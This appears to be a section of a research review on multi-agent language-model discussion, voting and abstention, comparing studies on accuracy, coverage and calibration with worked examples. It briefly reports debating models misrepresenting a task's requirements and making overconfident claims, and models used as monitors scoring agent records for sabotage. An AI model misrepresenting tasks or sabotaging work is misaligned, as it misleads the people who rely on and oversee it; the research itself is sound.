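The most direct test of whether discussion reduces abstention would compare how many questions a group declines before and after discussing them. None of the studies described here reports both numbers, although some report similar counts, so the claim that discussion reduces abstention is inferred from changes in agreement and confidence.

In the study by Pitre and colleagues, most discussions ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. About 24% ended after the first round, in which the agents answered alone, and about 63% ended before the fifth. A group that answered only when everyone agreed, and otherwise abstained, would therefore have answered roughly a quarter of the questions without discussion and about six in ten with it. Groups that finished in the first round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer discussions,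 which probably involved harder questions.

The two models in Vamosi and Forkert's experiment settled nearly all their disagreements by debating. The second model disputed about 7% of the first one's answers on the easiest type of question and about a quarter on the hardest, but only 148 questions, or 1.5% of the total, ended in disagreement. If the models had abstained whenever they disagreed, they would have declined more than a tenth of the questions before debating and only those 148 afterwards. Accuracy improved, so many of the extra answers were worth giving.

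Pitre and colleagues also found that at least one agent replied "UNKNOWN" in 46% of discussions. After about half of these replies, the same agent gave a definite answer in the next round, but the share varied widely between sets of questions.

| | Blank replies | Reasoning without an answer | Definite answer in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 10% | 76% | 11% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 47% | 48% | 40% |
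| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 20% | 78% | 64% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 54% | 32% | 75% |
| All six sets | 37% | 53% | 50% |

More than a third of the UNKNOWN replies were blank. These may be technical failures that a second attempt could fix without discussion. Replies with reasoning but no answer are closer to real abstentions, and they were the most common kind on both MMLU and MedQA. Yet agents usually went on to answer on MMLU and hardly ever did on MedQA.

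These figures don't give the net change, because they leave out agents that moved from an answer to UNKNOWN. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents abstain in the first round and half of them answer in the second. If 50 of the other 900 start abstaining, the number of abstentions is still 100.

### A fact-checking system with several roles

Adding agents doesn't by itself reduce abstention. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested several ways of checking 300 claims against prepared evidence. In one, a single model, the judge, labelled each claim as supported, refuted, having conflicting evidence or lacking enough information. In another, the same model judged each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and a vote among its five answers decided the verdict.

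The third method, the Tribunal, gave models separate roles. Two proposed quotations for or against the claim. An auditor then judged what each quotation showed, without knowing which model had proposed it or which side it was meant to support. Code counted a quotation only if the auditor's reading matched the proposer's, and the Tribunal abstained if no quotation passed.

| | Verdict given | Not enough information, or abstained | Failed to finish | Right when it gave a verdict |
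|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge (9 billion parameters) | 203 | 93 | 4 | 75% |
| Vote of five by the small judge | 212 | 88 | 0 | 77% |
| Small Tribunal | 166 | 132 | 2 | 78% |
| Larger judge (27 billion parameters) | 146 | 151 | 3 | 81% |
| Larger Tribunal | 153 | 147 | 0 | 79% |

The small Tribunal abstained on 39 more claims than the small judge did, while the larger Tribunal and the larger judge abstained on almost the same number. Neither comparison measures the effect of discussion, because the models in a Tribunal never revised their verdicts after seeing one another's. The Tribunal also treats disagreement between a proposer and the auditor as a reason to abstain, whereas in a discussion they could resolve it.

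Some of the Tribunals' abstentions came from their rules. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's economy, but the evidence gave figures between 8% and 11%. Three of the judges that Pavlíček and colleagues tested refuted the claim, but every Tribunal abstained because a rule required the claim to state the period that the figures covered.

Several roles together can also answer when a single model would abstain. In a second test, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both judges declined to give a verdict. In the small Tribunal, both proposers quoted the passage as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed, so the Tribunal ruled the claim false. All three roles used the same model and made the same mistake,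 and the procedure treated their agreement as confirmation.

That was not the usual result. With the relevant evidence removed, the small judge still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims and the small Tribunal on 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When doubt spreads

Agents can also converge on abstaining. If two agents in a group of three reply "I don't know", the third may drop an answer it would have given alone. Converging on abstention can be an improvement. If two agents have silently assumed a weight for the dog in the earlier dosing question, and the third points out that the question doesn't give one, all three should abstain.

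The direction in which a discussion moves a group may therefore depend on what the agents tell one another. The three agents who shared a document crossed their threshold because each learned that the others leaned toward A. If they had said only "I abstain", none of them would have had a reason to become more confident in A. In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents saw one another's answers, confidence scores and explanations, which gave them much more information than an abstention alone would.

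Some evidence suggests that debate can lead to more abstention. Pavlíček and colleagues describe DebateCV, a fact-checking system in which two models argue opposite sides of a claim and a third decides. Its developers found that without special training, the deciding model tended to return neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive. This may be because hearing a good case for each side makes any question look unresolved.

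Group size could matter too. Pitre and colleagues found that in 37% of the failed discussions among seven agents, an agent replied UNKNOWN and the group then failed to reach a sound answer, compared with 21% of the other failed discussions. That would fit with doubt spreading through larger groups. But a group of seven has more members who might reply UNKNOWN, so the comparison doesn't show that they influenced one another.

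Hu and Qu found that repeated text moved models toward an answer if it was among the listed options, but had little effect if it was not. This suggests that an agent would be more likely to follow others in abstaining if "unknown" were one of its options, though Hu and Qu did not test this.

### Advice before a vote

Discussion can also turn abstentions into votes by giving an opinion to members who had none. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2019) study this in *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*. Everyone in their model wants the group to choose the better of two policies, but only some members, the experts, have any information about which is better, and that information can be wrong. Each expert can recommend a policy to an audience of non-experts before a majority vote, in which any member may abstain.

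Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, and there are four non-experts. If the non-experts abstain, the experts decide by majority and are right 78.4% of the time. Now suppose all four non-experts listen to the same expert and vote as that expert recommends. That expert then controls five of the seven votes, so the other two experts can't change the result, and the group is right only 70% of the time.

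A non-expert in this position has advice that is right 70% of the time but should still abstain. As with the shared document, the problem is that five votes depend on a single piece of information.

Advice does no harm if every expert has an audience of the same size. With six non-experts, two for each expert, each expert controls three votes and the group is again right 78.4% of the time, even though nobody abstains. Buechel and Mechtenberg conclude that non-experts should not follow recommendations when some experts have much larger audiences than others. They also tested the model in the laboratory and found that communication before the vote could make the group's decisions worse.

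## Whether discussion makes the answers more accurate

Discussion can lead a group to give more right answers and still make it less useful. The group in the earlier example answers 60 of 100 questions before discussion and would get 70 right if it had to answer them all. Suppose discussion leaves that 70 unchanged but makes the members agree more often, so the group now answers 90.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
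|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 54 | 66 |
| Wrong answers given | 6 | 24 |
| Right answers withheld | 16 | 4 |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 73% |
| Score at a penalty of 1 | 48 | 42 |
| Score at a penalty of 3 | 36 | −6 |

After discussion, the group gives 12 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. This change is harmful overall if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than two thirds (12/18) of the credit for a right one. The discussion also didn't help the group choose which questions to answer. The group would have got 40% of the questions it first withheld right (16 of 40), and it got the same share of the extra ones right (12 of 30), as we would expect if it had picked them at random.

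More accurate answers could make up for the 30 lost abstentions. At a penalty of 1, the score would match the earlier one if 69 of the 90 answers were right instead of 66. At a penalty of 3, at least 77 would have to be right. This discussion would therefore have to add about 3 right answers per 100 questions in the first case and 11 in the second.

### Why accuracy might stay the same

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a theoretical reason to expect that discussion won't improve accuracy. In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

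Suppose five identical agents give the right answer a weight of 3 and the only wrong answer a weight of 2, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers are right. Adding those answers gives weights of 6 and 4, which is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, the weights become 8 and 2, and each agent's chance of being right rises to 80%. If all five are wrong, it falls to 30%. Averaged over everything that could happen in the round, it stays at exactly 60%:

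E[pₜ | beliefs after round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁,

where pₜ is the agent's chance of giving the right answer after round t. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. It also assumes that the answers an agent sees are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. The second assumption holds for identical agents who all see one another's answers. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups, using a measure of the whole group's beliefs instead of each agent's.

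Their theorem is about individual agents. In the five-agent example, one can also work out what happens to the group:

| | Before discussion | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent is right | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| The majority is right | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| All five agree | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 88.4% | 84.5% |

The majority vote is slightly less accurate after the discussion because the agents have all moved in the same direction, so their errors are no longer independent. If this group answered only when all five agents agreed, discussion would raise its coverage by about 40% and lower its selective accuracy by four points, without changing how often each agent was right.

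Choi and colleagues tested their theory on seven question sets, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine. They had five copies of one small model debate for two, three or five rounds, and tried three ways of connecting them. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets, using the best-performing kind of debate for each model.

| | One agent | Independent vote of five | Best debate |
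|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But voting's lead over debate with Qwen depends heavily on the arithmetic set, where voting was 99% accurate and debate 76%. Without that set, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded.

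Debate was also more accurate than the vote in some individual comparisons. When the Qwen agents took roles such as doctor and psychologist, they got 84.2% of the medical questions right after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for the vote. With a larger Qwen model, the vote and the best debate were within half a point of each other on both sets tested.

The theory's weakest assumption is that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. To test how much this assumption matters, Choi and colleagues ran a debate in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in an ordinary debate. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. But the result suggests that discussion could make answers much more accurate if agents gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

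### When a correct minority can win

Mansuri and colleagues model how an agent with the right answer might persuade a group that is mostly wrong. The question has two possible answers. Each agent has a private belief, makes a public statement, and sees the statements of at least three others. If most of those others disagree with it, the agent states their answer instead of its own with probability c, the withholding rate. An agent that does so comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a.

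Otherwise the agent states its own belief. Seeing disagreement can make an agent reconsider, whether its answer is right or wrong. So an agent that speaks up for the right answer may convince others, but it may also lose confidence in that answer. The net correction rate γ is the first effect minus the second. For example, if agents facing unanimous disagreement always reconsider and then choose the right answer 60% of the time, γ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

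When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents who believe the right answer by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

This is above 1, so that the minority grows, only if c is below the critical rate

c* = γ/(γ + a).

With γ = 0.2 and a = 0.3, c* is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Suppose 100 agents have the right answer in a much larger group that is wrong. If they withhold their dissent 30% of the time, 30 go along with the majority, and 9 of them come to believe the majority's answer. The 70 who speak up produce a net gain of 14, so the minority grows to 105. If they withhold their dissent 50% of the time, the minority loses 15 and gains 10, so it shrinks to 95.

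If agents who reconsider are more likely to end up wrong than right, γ is negative and the minority cannot grow even when everyone speaks up. If agents never come to believe what they say to fit in, c* is 1 and the minority can recover at any withholding rate below 1.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on a task that groups could solve only by pooling each agent's private clues. They compared each agent's public statement with the answer it gave when told that nobody else would see it. The further the withholding rate was above c*, the less discussion improved on a vote on the group's initial answers. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of questions but was unclear on a third, MuSiQue, where the net correction rate was always negative.

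The researchers also controlled how often agents withheld dissent in four models. Making agents always withhold it removed nearly all the gain from discussion. Making them always state it helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

Reasoning models withheld dissent less often than GPT-4o-mini, but discussion improved their accuracy less. They were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, which lowers c*, and they tended to share only the clues that supported their own answer. Discussion improved their accuracy more when reasoning was switched off.

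These tasks favour discussion because an initial vote cannot use clues that members have not yet shared. The model leaves out shared clues, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start. Still, it identifies a behaviour, withholding dissent, that affects both accuracy and abstention. Suppose two of five agents privately disagree with the other three, and each independently withholds its dissent half the time. The group will look unanimous in a quarter of such cases, so a rule that abstains on disagreement will miss them.

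### Jurors who share evidence

Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, study what happens when members of a group, called jurors, share evidence. In their model, a fixed stock of evidence contains more items for option A, the better one, than for option B. Each juror starts with the same number of randomly drawn items and favours the option that more of those items support. A juror whose items are evenly split abstains.

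The jurors take a majority vote. Those who disagree with the result reveal all their evidence for their side, and everyone votes again. This continues until all the jurors agree or the dissenters have nothing new to reveal.

In one example, five items of evidence support A and four support B, and each of three jurors has three items. Two jurors have two items for A and one for B, so A wins the first vote. The third has one item for A and two for B that the others haven't seen. After the third juror reveals those two, the others have three items for B and two for A, so they switch. Everyone now supports B, so nobody has a reason to reveal more evidence for A, and the discussion ends with the wrong answer.

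Bauer and Haret prove when this happens in very large groups. Suppose there are 100 items, 60 for A and 40 for B, and each juror starts with an odd number of them, so nobody begins with a tie.

| Items each juror starts with | First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39 | A | B | B |
| 41 to 63 | A | B | A |
| 69 to 79 | A | A | A |
| 81 or more | A | Not needed | A |

B's supporters are outvoted at first, so they reveal all 40 items for B. Jurors who started with 39 items or fewer cannot have enough evidence for A to outweigh those 40, so they all switch to B. If jurors started with at least 41 items, some have more than 40 for A and keep supporting it. When these jurors lose the second vote, they reveal all the evidence for A, and the group switches back to A.

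Discussion therefore ends well only if each juror begins with more than 40% of all the evidence. Bauer and Haret think jurors with less are probably more realistic. In their simulations, groups of such jurors could do better when evidence for A was somewhat harder to find than evidence for B. A's supporters then started in the minority, so they revealed their evidence first.

The same rules can turn abstentions into wrong votes. Suppose 16 items support A and 14 support B, and each juror in a very large group draws two. About 51% draw one of each and abstain, while 28% vote for A and 21% for B. A wins, so B's supporters reveal all 14 items for B. Everyone then votes for B, including those who had abstained, because no juror has more than two items for A.

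In the model, jurors give every item equal weight and share evidence only when they are outvoted. Real agents might recognize that one strong argument outweighs several weak ones, or volunteer evidence that supports the other side.

### Experiments that included a vote

To measure what discussion adds, researchers need to compare it with a vote on the same agents' initial answers. Comparing it with a single agent would mix the benefits of voting with those of discussion.

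*Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better results. The researchers gave 325 practice questions from the US medical licensing exam to five instances of GPT-4. If the answers differed, a facilitator program summarized the reasoning, asked a question about the disagreement, and had all five answer again until they agreed. The initial majority answer was right on 91.7% of questions, and the final consensus on 94.7%.

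Where the initial answers differed, discussion corrected ten wrong majorities and overturned two right ones. These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the change came from agents learning from one another, from the facilitator's question, or from simply trying again. The council reached the right answer only when at least one member had started with it.

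Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, testing several procedures on 2,450 difficult medical questions. In one, the open committee, five agents reviewed one another's answers and knew which agent had written each one. Another, the evidence board, collected the agents' arguments without naming who made them.

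| | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.9% | 1 |
| Independent vote of five | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| Evidence board | 41.9% | 6.1 |
| Open committee | 42.2% | 10.7 |

The committee was 2.3 points more accurate than a single answer, but voting alone accounts for about half of that. Discussion added 1.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.90, and used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. The evidence board's gain of 0.83 points over the vote could be due to chance. At a penalty of 1, the group in the opening example would need a gain of three points, and these gains are only about one point.

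The groups often failed to choose the right answer even when one of their agents had started with it. The share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer was 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the group's final accuracy. When the most common initial answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the committee still chose the most common answer 73% of the time, and the evidence board did so 60% of the time.

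Ji and colleagues also tested four ways of connecting five agents, and more than 90% of the discussions ended after one round. Forcing every group to complete six rounds did not consistently improve accuracy, and it used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single answer.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports worse results for smaller models. The researchers formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with copies of one model and some mixed. The table shows how two rounds of debate changed the accuracy of the groups' majority votes.

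| | Groups that improved | Average change | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0 of 10 | −3.4 points | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 3 of 10 | −3.4 points | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6 of 10 | +0.3 points | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Accuracy fell most, from 40% to 28% on MMLU, in a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistral agents. It rose most, from 57.8% to 63.4%, in a group with one of each model, but GPT-4o-mini did better alone, getting 82.6% of those questions right. Each group answered five random samples of 100 questions, and many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

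It is hard to tell why GPT-4 gained from discussion when these groups mostly didn't. GPT-4 is a stronger model, and the council had a facilitator and kept discussing until everyone agreed. The type of question may also matter, since the clearest gains over a vote in these studies were on medical questions. But Llama's debates did worse than its vote on the medical questions Choi and colleagues used, so that pattern isn't reliable.

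### Estimates instead of votes

When the answer is a number, averaging the agents' independent estimates serves much the same purpose as a vote. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, compared such averages with the consensus that three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached in a chat of up to ten rounds.

The groups of three models estimated how many discs were in a jar, rated 100 machine-learning papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup. On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the models' initial estimates. On the jar task, the average squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164, and discussion worked better than only showing each model the others' numbers.

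The gain on the sabotage task probably didn't come from discussion making the models more suspicious of everything. The main analysis couldn't rule this out, because it covered only the 25 records that contained sabotage, and more suspicion of everything would improve the models' score on those. But the groups still gave all 25 harmless records low suspicion scores after discussion.

Groups of three copies of one model gained no accuracy from discussion on the two tasks where the researchers tested them. This fits Choi and colleagues' theory, in which discussion does not make identical agents more likely to be right. Discussion may help different models more, though the best single model was still more accurate than the mixed group on three of the four tasks. The best model was Google's on two of those tasks and Anthropic's on the third, so an operator might not know in advance which to use.

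These groups reached agreement in all 600 discussions of the papers and in 149 of the 150 discussions of records with sabotage. A rule to abstain when the group couldn't agree would therefore have produced only one abstention in 750 discussions.

### Comparisons that leave out the vote

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger failure of discussion, but it did not measure accuracy. Five small models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o picked the best draft. In the debate, an agent defended each draft, and GPT-4o chose a winner after reading the arguments. GPT-4o then judged the results, giving the baseline a win rate of 82.5% and the debate 13.8%.

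GPT-4o therefore helped choose the baseline's answers and then judged them, so it may simply have picked the same drafts again. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, matched GPT-4o's verdicts only 68% of the time. A correct draft can also lose because it is less clear or complete. The defenders argued for fixed drafts instead of revising their own answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether discussion helps agents correct their mistakes.

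*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares pairs of models that debate with the better model of each pair working alone. The models had to find errors in answers written by other models. In the initial tests, pairs that tried to reach a consensus performed close to the average of their two members. When one model was much stronger, it often gave up a correct judgement to agree with the weaker one. Pairs that argued for opposite sides did far worse than the stronger model alone, partly because they made overconfident claims and misrepresented the task's requirements.

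Chen and colleagues prove that hiding disagreements from an ideal judge can never improve the judge's decisions, and makes them worse if seeing the disagreements would sometimes have changed the verdict. The models tended to make different mistakes, so perfectly combining two of them would have removed 18% to 77% of the better one's errors, depending on the pair and the task. The researchers report that a more collaborative kind of debate achieves some of this improvement and beats voting that uses the same resources.

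### If the groups could have abstained

None of these experiments with language models gave agents an explicit option to abstain; only the jurors in Bauer and Haret's model can. GPT-4 didn't choose an answer in a few of its initial replies in the medical council, but the council discussed each question until everyone agreed on an answer.

The published counts for the medical council are enough to estimate the effect of a rule that it answer only when all five members agree. Before discussion, the members all agreed on the right answer to 254 questions and on a wrong answer to 7. After discussion, they agreed on an answer to all 325. The counts differ slightly between tables, so the figures below are approximate.

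| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, answering only if unanimous | 261 | 254 | 7 | 97.3% |
| Before discussion, answering everything by majority | 325 | 298 | 27 | 91.7% |
| After discussion | 325 | 308 | 17 | 94.8% |

Discussion removed every abstention and lowered selective accuracy by 2.5 points, but it also made the group better at answering the disputed questions. Of the 64 extra answers, 54 were right and 10 were wrong, so they raise the total score unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 5.4 times the credit for a right one. A majority vote on those questions would have given 44 right answers and 20 wrong ones, lowering that limit to 2.2. When the penalty is between 2.2 and 5.4 times the credit, the group should answer the disputed questions if it can discuss them first and abstain if it can only vote. At a penalty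 of 9, which could suit a serious medical decision, it should abstain either way.

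## Group procedures that keep abstention useful

If a group stops abstaining once its agents discuss a question, a designer can change how the group decides. The simplest option is to change the rule that ends the discussion.

### Voting or consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* compared such rules in groups of three Llama 3 agents. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed a question for three rounds, each wrote a final answer, and they voted on those answers. Under the consensus rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended as soon as enough of them agreed. Kaesberg's (2024) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, also tested having a new agent, the judge, read the three final answers and write its own.

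One of the tests, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that can't be answered from the passage the agents were given. The agents were supposed to reply "UNKNOWN" to those. The scores measure how closely the reply matches the official answer, with 100 for a perfect match.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning first | 53.8 | 68.0 |
| Voting | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Judge | 57.2 | 65.7 |
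| Consensus | 43.6 | 56.4 |

The consensus groups did better than the voting groups on the unanswerable questions, and stricter consensus rules did better still. But the consensus groups scored about 13 points lower overall than the voting groups, and a single agent also beat them. Since they did better on the unanswerable questions, they must have done more than 13 points worse on the answerable ones.

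Kaesberg suggests that voting fails because many unanswerable questions are written to mislead. One agent falls for a tempting answer and proposes it, and the others vote for it. Under a consensus rule, several agents in a row have to accept the answer. But consensus groups may have replied "UNKNOWN" more often to all questions, which would also raise their scores on unanswerable questions and lower them on the rest. In that case, consensus would work like a stricter threshold for answering, without making the groups better at recognizing which questions have no answer.

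Discussion length also differed. The voting groups always talked for at least three rounds, whereas 87% of the larger model's groups that needed unanimity finished in one. The extra discussion may explain some of the voting groups' trouble with unanswerable questions.

An operator could also treat a tied vote as a reason to abstain. This would work badly with approval voting, in which agents can vote for as many answers as they like. On 91% of the SQuAD questions, the larger model's groups reached the fifth and last round still undecided. The agents tended to approve every answer, so a tie was poor evidence of doubt.

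### Separate drafts and shared confidence

In an ordinary discussion, the first agent proposes an answer and the others often just improve it. *Voting or Consensus?* tested several ways to get more varied answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. It scored how similar the agents' final answers were, with 1 meaning identical.

| | Similarity | Accuracy |
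|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| Each agent drafts an answer alone first | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Agents see only the answers from the previous round | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Agents have instructions to be critical | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Agents share their reasoning but not their answers | 0.916 | 51.9% |

The two methods that limited contact between agents helped most. Telling agents to criticize one another made their answers as varied as those two methods did but hardly improved accuracy. Having agents share only their reasoning, which should have made them less likely to copy an answer, made their answers more alike and less accurate.

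These agents had to choose yes or no, so the experiment didn't measure abstention. But separate drafts would also record how much the agents disagreed before they influenced one another, so an operator could withhold an answer that became unanimous only during the discussion.

Another remedy is to let agents see how confident the others are, so that a doubtful majority doesn't outweigh a well-informed member. Kaesberg tried this by attaching a confidence score to each answer before the vote. The scores came from asking the agent, from the probabilities of the words in its answer, or from how little its answer had changed between rounds. None clearly improved accuracy, and labelling every answer 100% confident worked about as well.

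None of these methods adjusted the scores to match how often similar answers had been right, and doing so could make a large difference. Suppose two agents choose A with 90% confidence and a third chooses B with 80%. Suppose also that A and B are the only possible answers, that they are equally likely at first, and that the agents err independently. Taken at face value, the scores give odds of 9 × 9 to 4 in favor of A, a 95% chance that A is right.

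Now suppose past results show that the first two agents are right only 60% of the time when they report 90%, while the third agent's 80% is accurate. The odds in favor of A become 1.5 × 1.5 to 4, so B is more likely, with a 64% chance of being right. With a threshold of 75%, the group should abstain instead of confidently returning A. If the first two agents relied on the same evidence, the group should discount their agreement further.

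### Having other models check an answer

An answer can look sound because nobody has looked for what is missing. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), Feng and colleagues have other models critique a proposed answer before a chair decides whether to give it or abstain.

In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of review with a majority vote among several answers from the same model and with a debate in which agents defended assigned positions. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, questions with no known answer, fact-checking and academic subjects. "Answerable" is the share of answerable questions that the system got right, and "unanswerable" is the share of unanswerable questions that it recognized as such.

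| | Vote | Review | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answerable | 79.1% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1, unanswerable | 51.4% | 58.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answerable | 69.5% | 54.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unanswerable | 45.7% | 70.9% | 42.5% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, answerable | 63.0% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, unanswerable | 33.2% | 59.8% | 24.9% |

Review made all three models better at recognizing unanswerable questions and worse at answering answerable ones. Debate was about as accurate as the vote on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, it did slightly better than the vote with GPT-4.1 and worse with the two smaller models. One of Llama's debate results is identical to another method's on every measure, which may be a copying error, so Llama's debate average is less certain.

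Whether review is worthwhile depends on what share of the questions are unanswerable. With GPT-4.1, if half of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, review loses about 27 right answers and avoids about 35 errors compared with the vote. If only a tenth are unanswerable, it loses 49 right answers and avoids 7 errors, which is worthwhile only if the penalty per error is at least about 7 points. This calculation leaves out any errors that review prevented on answerable questions, so it may somewhat understate the benefit of review.

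Review didn't always improve the choice of when to abstain. On TruthfulQA, the set about misconceptions, GPT-4.1 abstained on almost the same share of unanswerable questions with the vote as with the review (50% and 51%). But the published scores imply that about 64% of abstentions after the vote were on unanswerable questions, compared with about 41% after the review, so most of the abstentions that the review added were unnecessary.

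### Discussing what to check

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a method in which two agents discuss which angles to consider before either answers a question. Their example is "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" Models tend to answer "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel, although the question has no definite answer without more context. Asking about the cathedral's history as well as the novel can reveal the conflict between them.

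One agent suggests angles, the other rejects unsuitable ones, and they agree on how much weight each should have. The system then answers the question from each angle and represents each answer as a direction in space, so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. It measures disagreement as

CAD = Σ αᵢθᵢ / Σ αᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between answer i and the weighted average of all the answers. The weight αᵢ depends on how relevant the angle is and how reliable its answer seems. If two equally weighted answers point in directions 90° apart, each is 45° from the average and CAD is 45°. If one has three times the weight of the other, CAD falls to about 32°. The system abstains if CAD exceeds a set limit, or if the average answer is close in meaning to "I don't know".

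Using two agents instead of one to choose the angles helped on some sets of questions. With GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the system recognized 77% of the unanswerable questions with one agent and 96% with two. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 83% to 91%. On fact-checking, using two agents raised the share of unanswerable questions recognized from 30% to 39%, but it made almost no difference on the other two sets.

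Discussion therefore doesn't have to reduce abstention, at least when agents discuss what to check and leave the answer until later. The largest gain deserves caution because the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 84 unanswerable questions. On the academic questions, the full method recognized fewer of the unanswerable ones (52%) than review (63%) or debate (58%).

### Giving a reason for abstaining

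An agent that abstains helps the other agents more by naming a missing detail, such as the dog's weight in the dosing question, than by saying only "I don't know".

Shopify's specialised models, described in the first section, give such reasons, so the coordinating model can request the missing information from the customer or try another specialist.

The method of Nguyen and colleagues also reports whether the system abstained because its answers conflicted or because it lacked knowledge. Two language models rated how informative the system's abstentions were on a scale from 1 to 100. The average ratings were between 75 and 85 on the four question sets, compared with 44 to 56 for the review method.

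In the fact-checking test, the system sometimes abstained correctly but gave the wrong reason. It reported missing knowledge for 14% of the claims where the evidence conflicted, and reported a conflict for 19% of those where evidence was lacking. Someone who acted on these labels would sometimes look for more evidence when they needed to weigh the evidence they already had.

### Calibrating the whole discussion

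Agreement after discussion is weak evidence that an answer is right, but an operator can check how often similar discussions have reached the right answer. Two methods presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 do this. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B as agents and allowed up to four rounds of discussion.

In *From Debate to Decision*, each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages these probabilities. Before taking new questions, the system runs the discussion on past questions with known answers and records the group's average probability for each right answer. It uses these records to set a cutoff that the right answer to a new question will exceed at least 95% of the time.

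For example, with 99 past questions, the cutoff is the fifth-lowest probability the group gave to a right answer. Suppose the cutoff is 20%. If the group gives answer A 85% and answer B 10%, only A meets the cutoff, so the system returns it. If the group gives A 70% and B 25%, both pass, and the system sends the two options to a person. If no answer passes, a person reviews the whole question.

This works even if the agents are overconfident or share the same errors, because the cutoff comes from the results of the whole procedure. The method assumes only that new questions come from the same population as the past ones and that the procedure stays the same. The 95% guarantee applies to how often the list of passing options contains the right answer, so the system can be right less often when only one option passes. Suppose that happens on 20 of 100 questions. If the right answer is missing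 from five of those 20 lists but is in all of the other 80, the returned answers are only 75% accurate, even though 95 of the 100 lists contain the right answer.

The guarantee also requires choosing the round in advance. It doesn't cover a system that checks after every round and answers as soon as only one option passes.

In tests on MMLU-Pro, agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 24% of the questions on which they had first disagreed. After the last round, they agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions. The method flagged 82% of these, about 480, and *From Debate to Decision* reports that it introduced only two new wrong answers. The share of errors caught, like any measure of abstention recall, should be read alongside coverage.

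When the system could stop early, the answers it gave before the last round were 90.0–96.8% accurate, depending on the subject. That was up to 22 percentage points better than stopping as soon as the agents agreed. The paper attributes the gain to the selection of questions answered early, since discussion didn't improve the agents' reasoning. It also found that simple thresholds on the average probability caught a similar share of wrong agreements, though without the guarantee.

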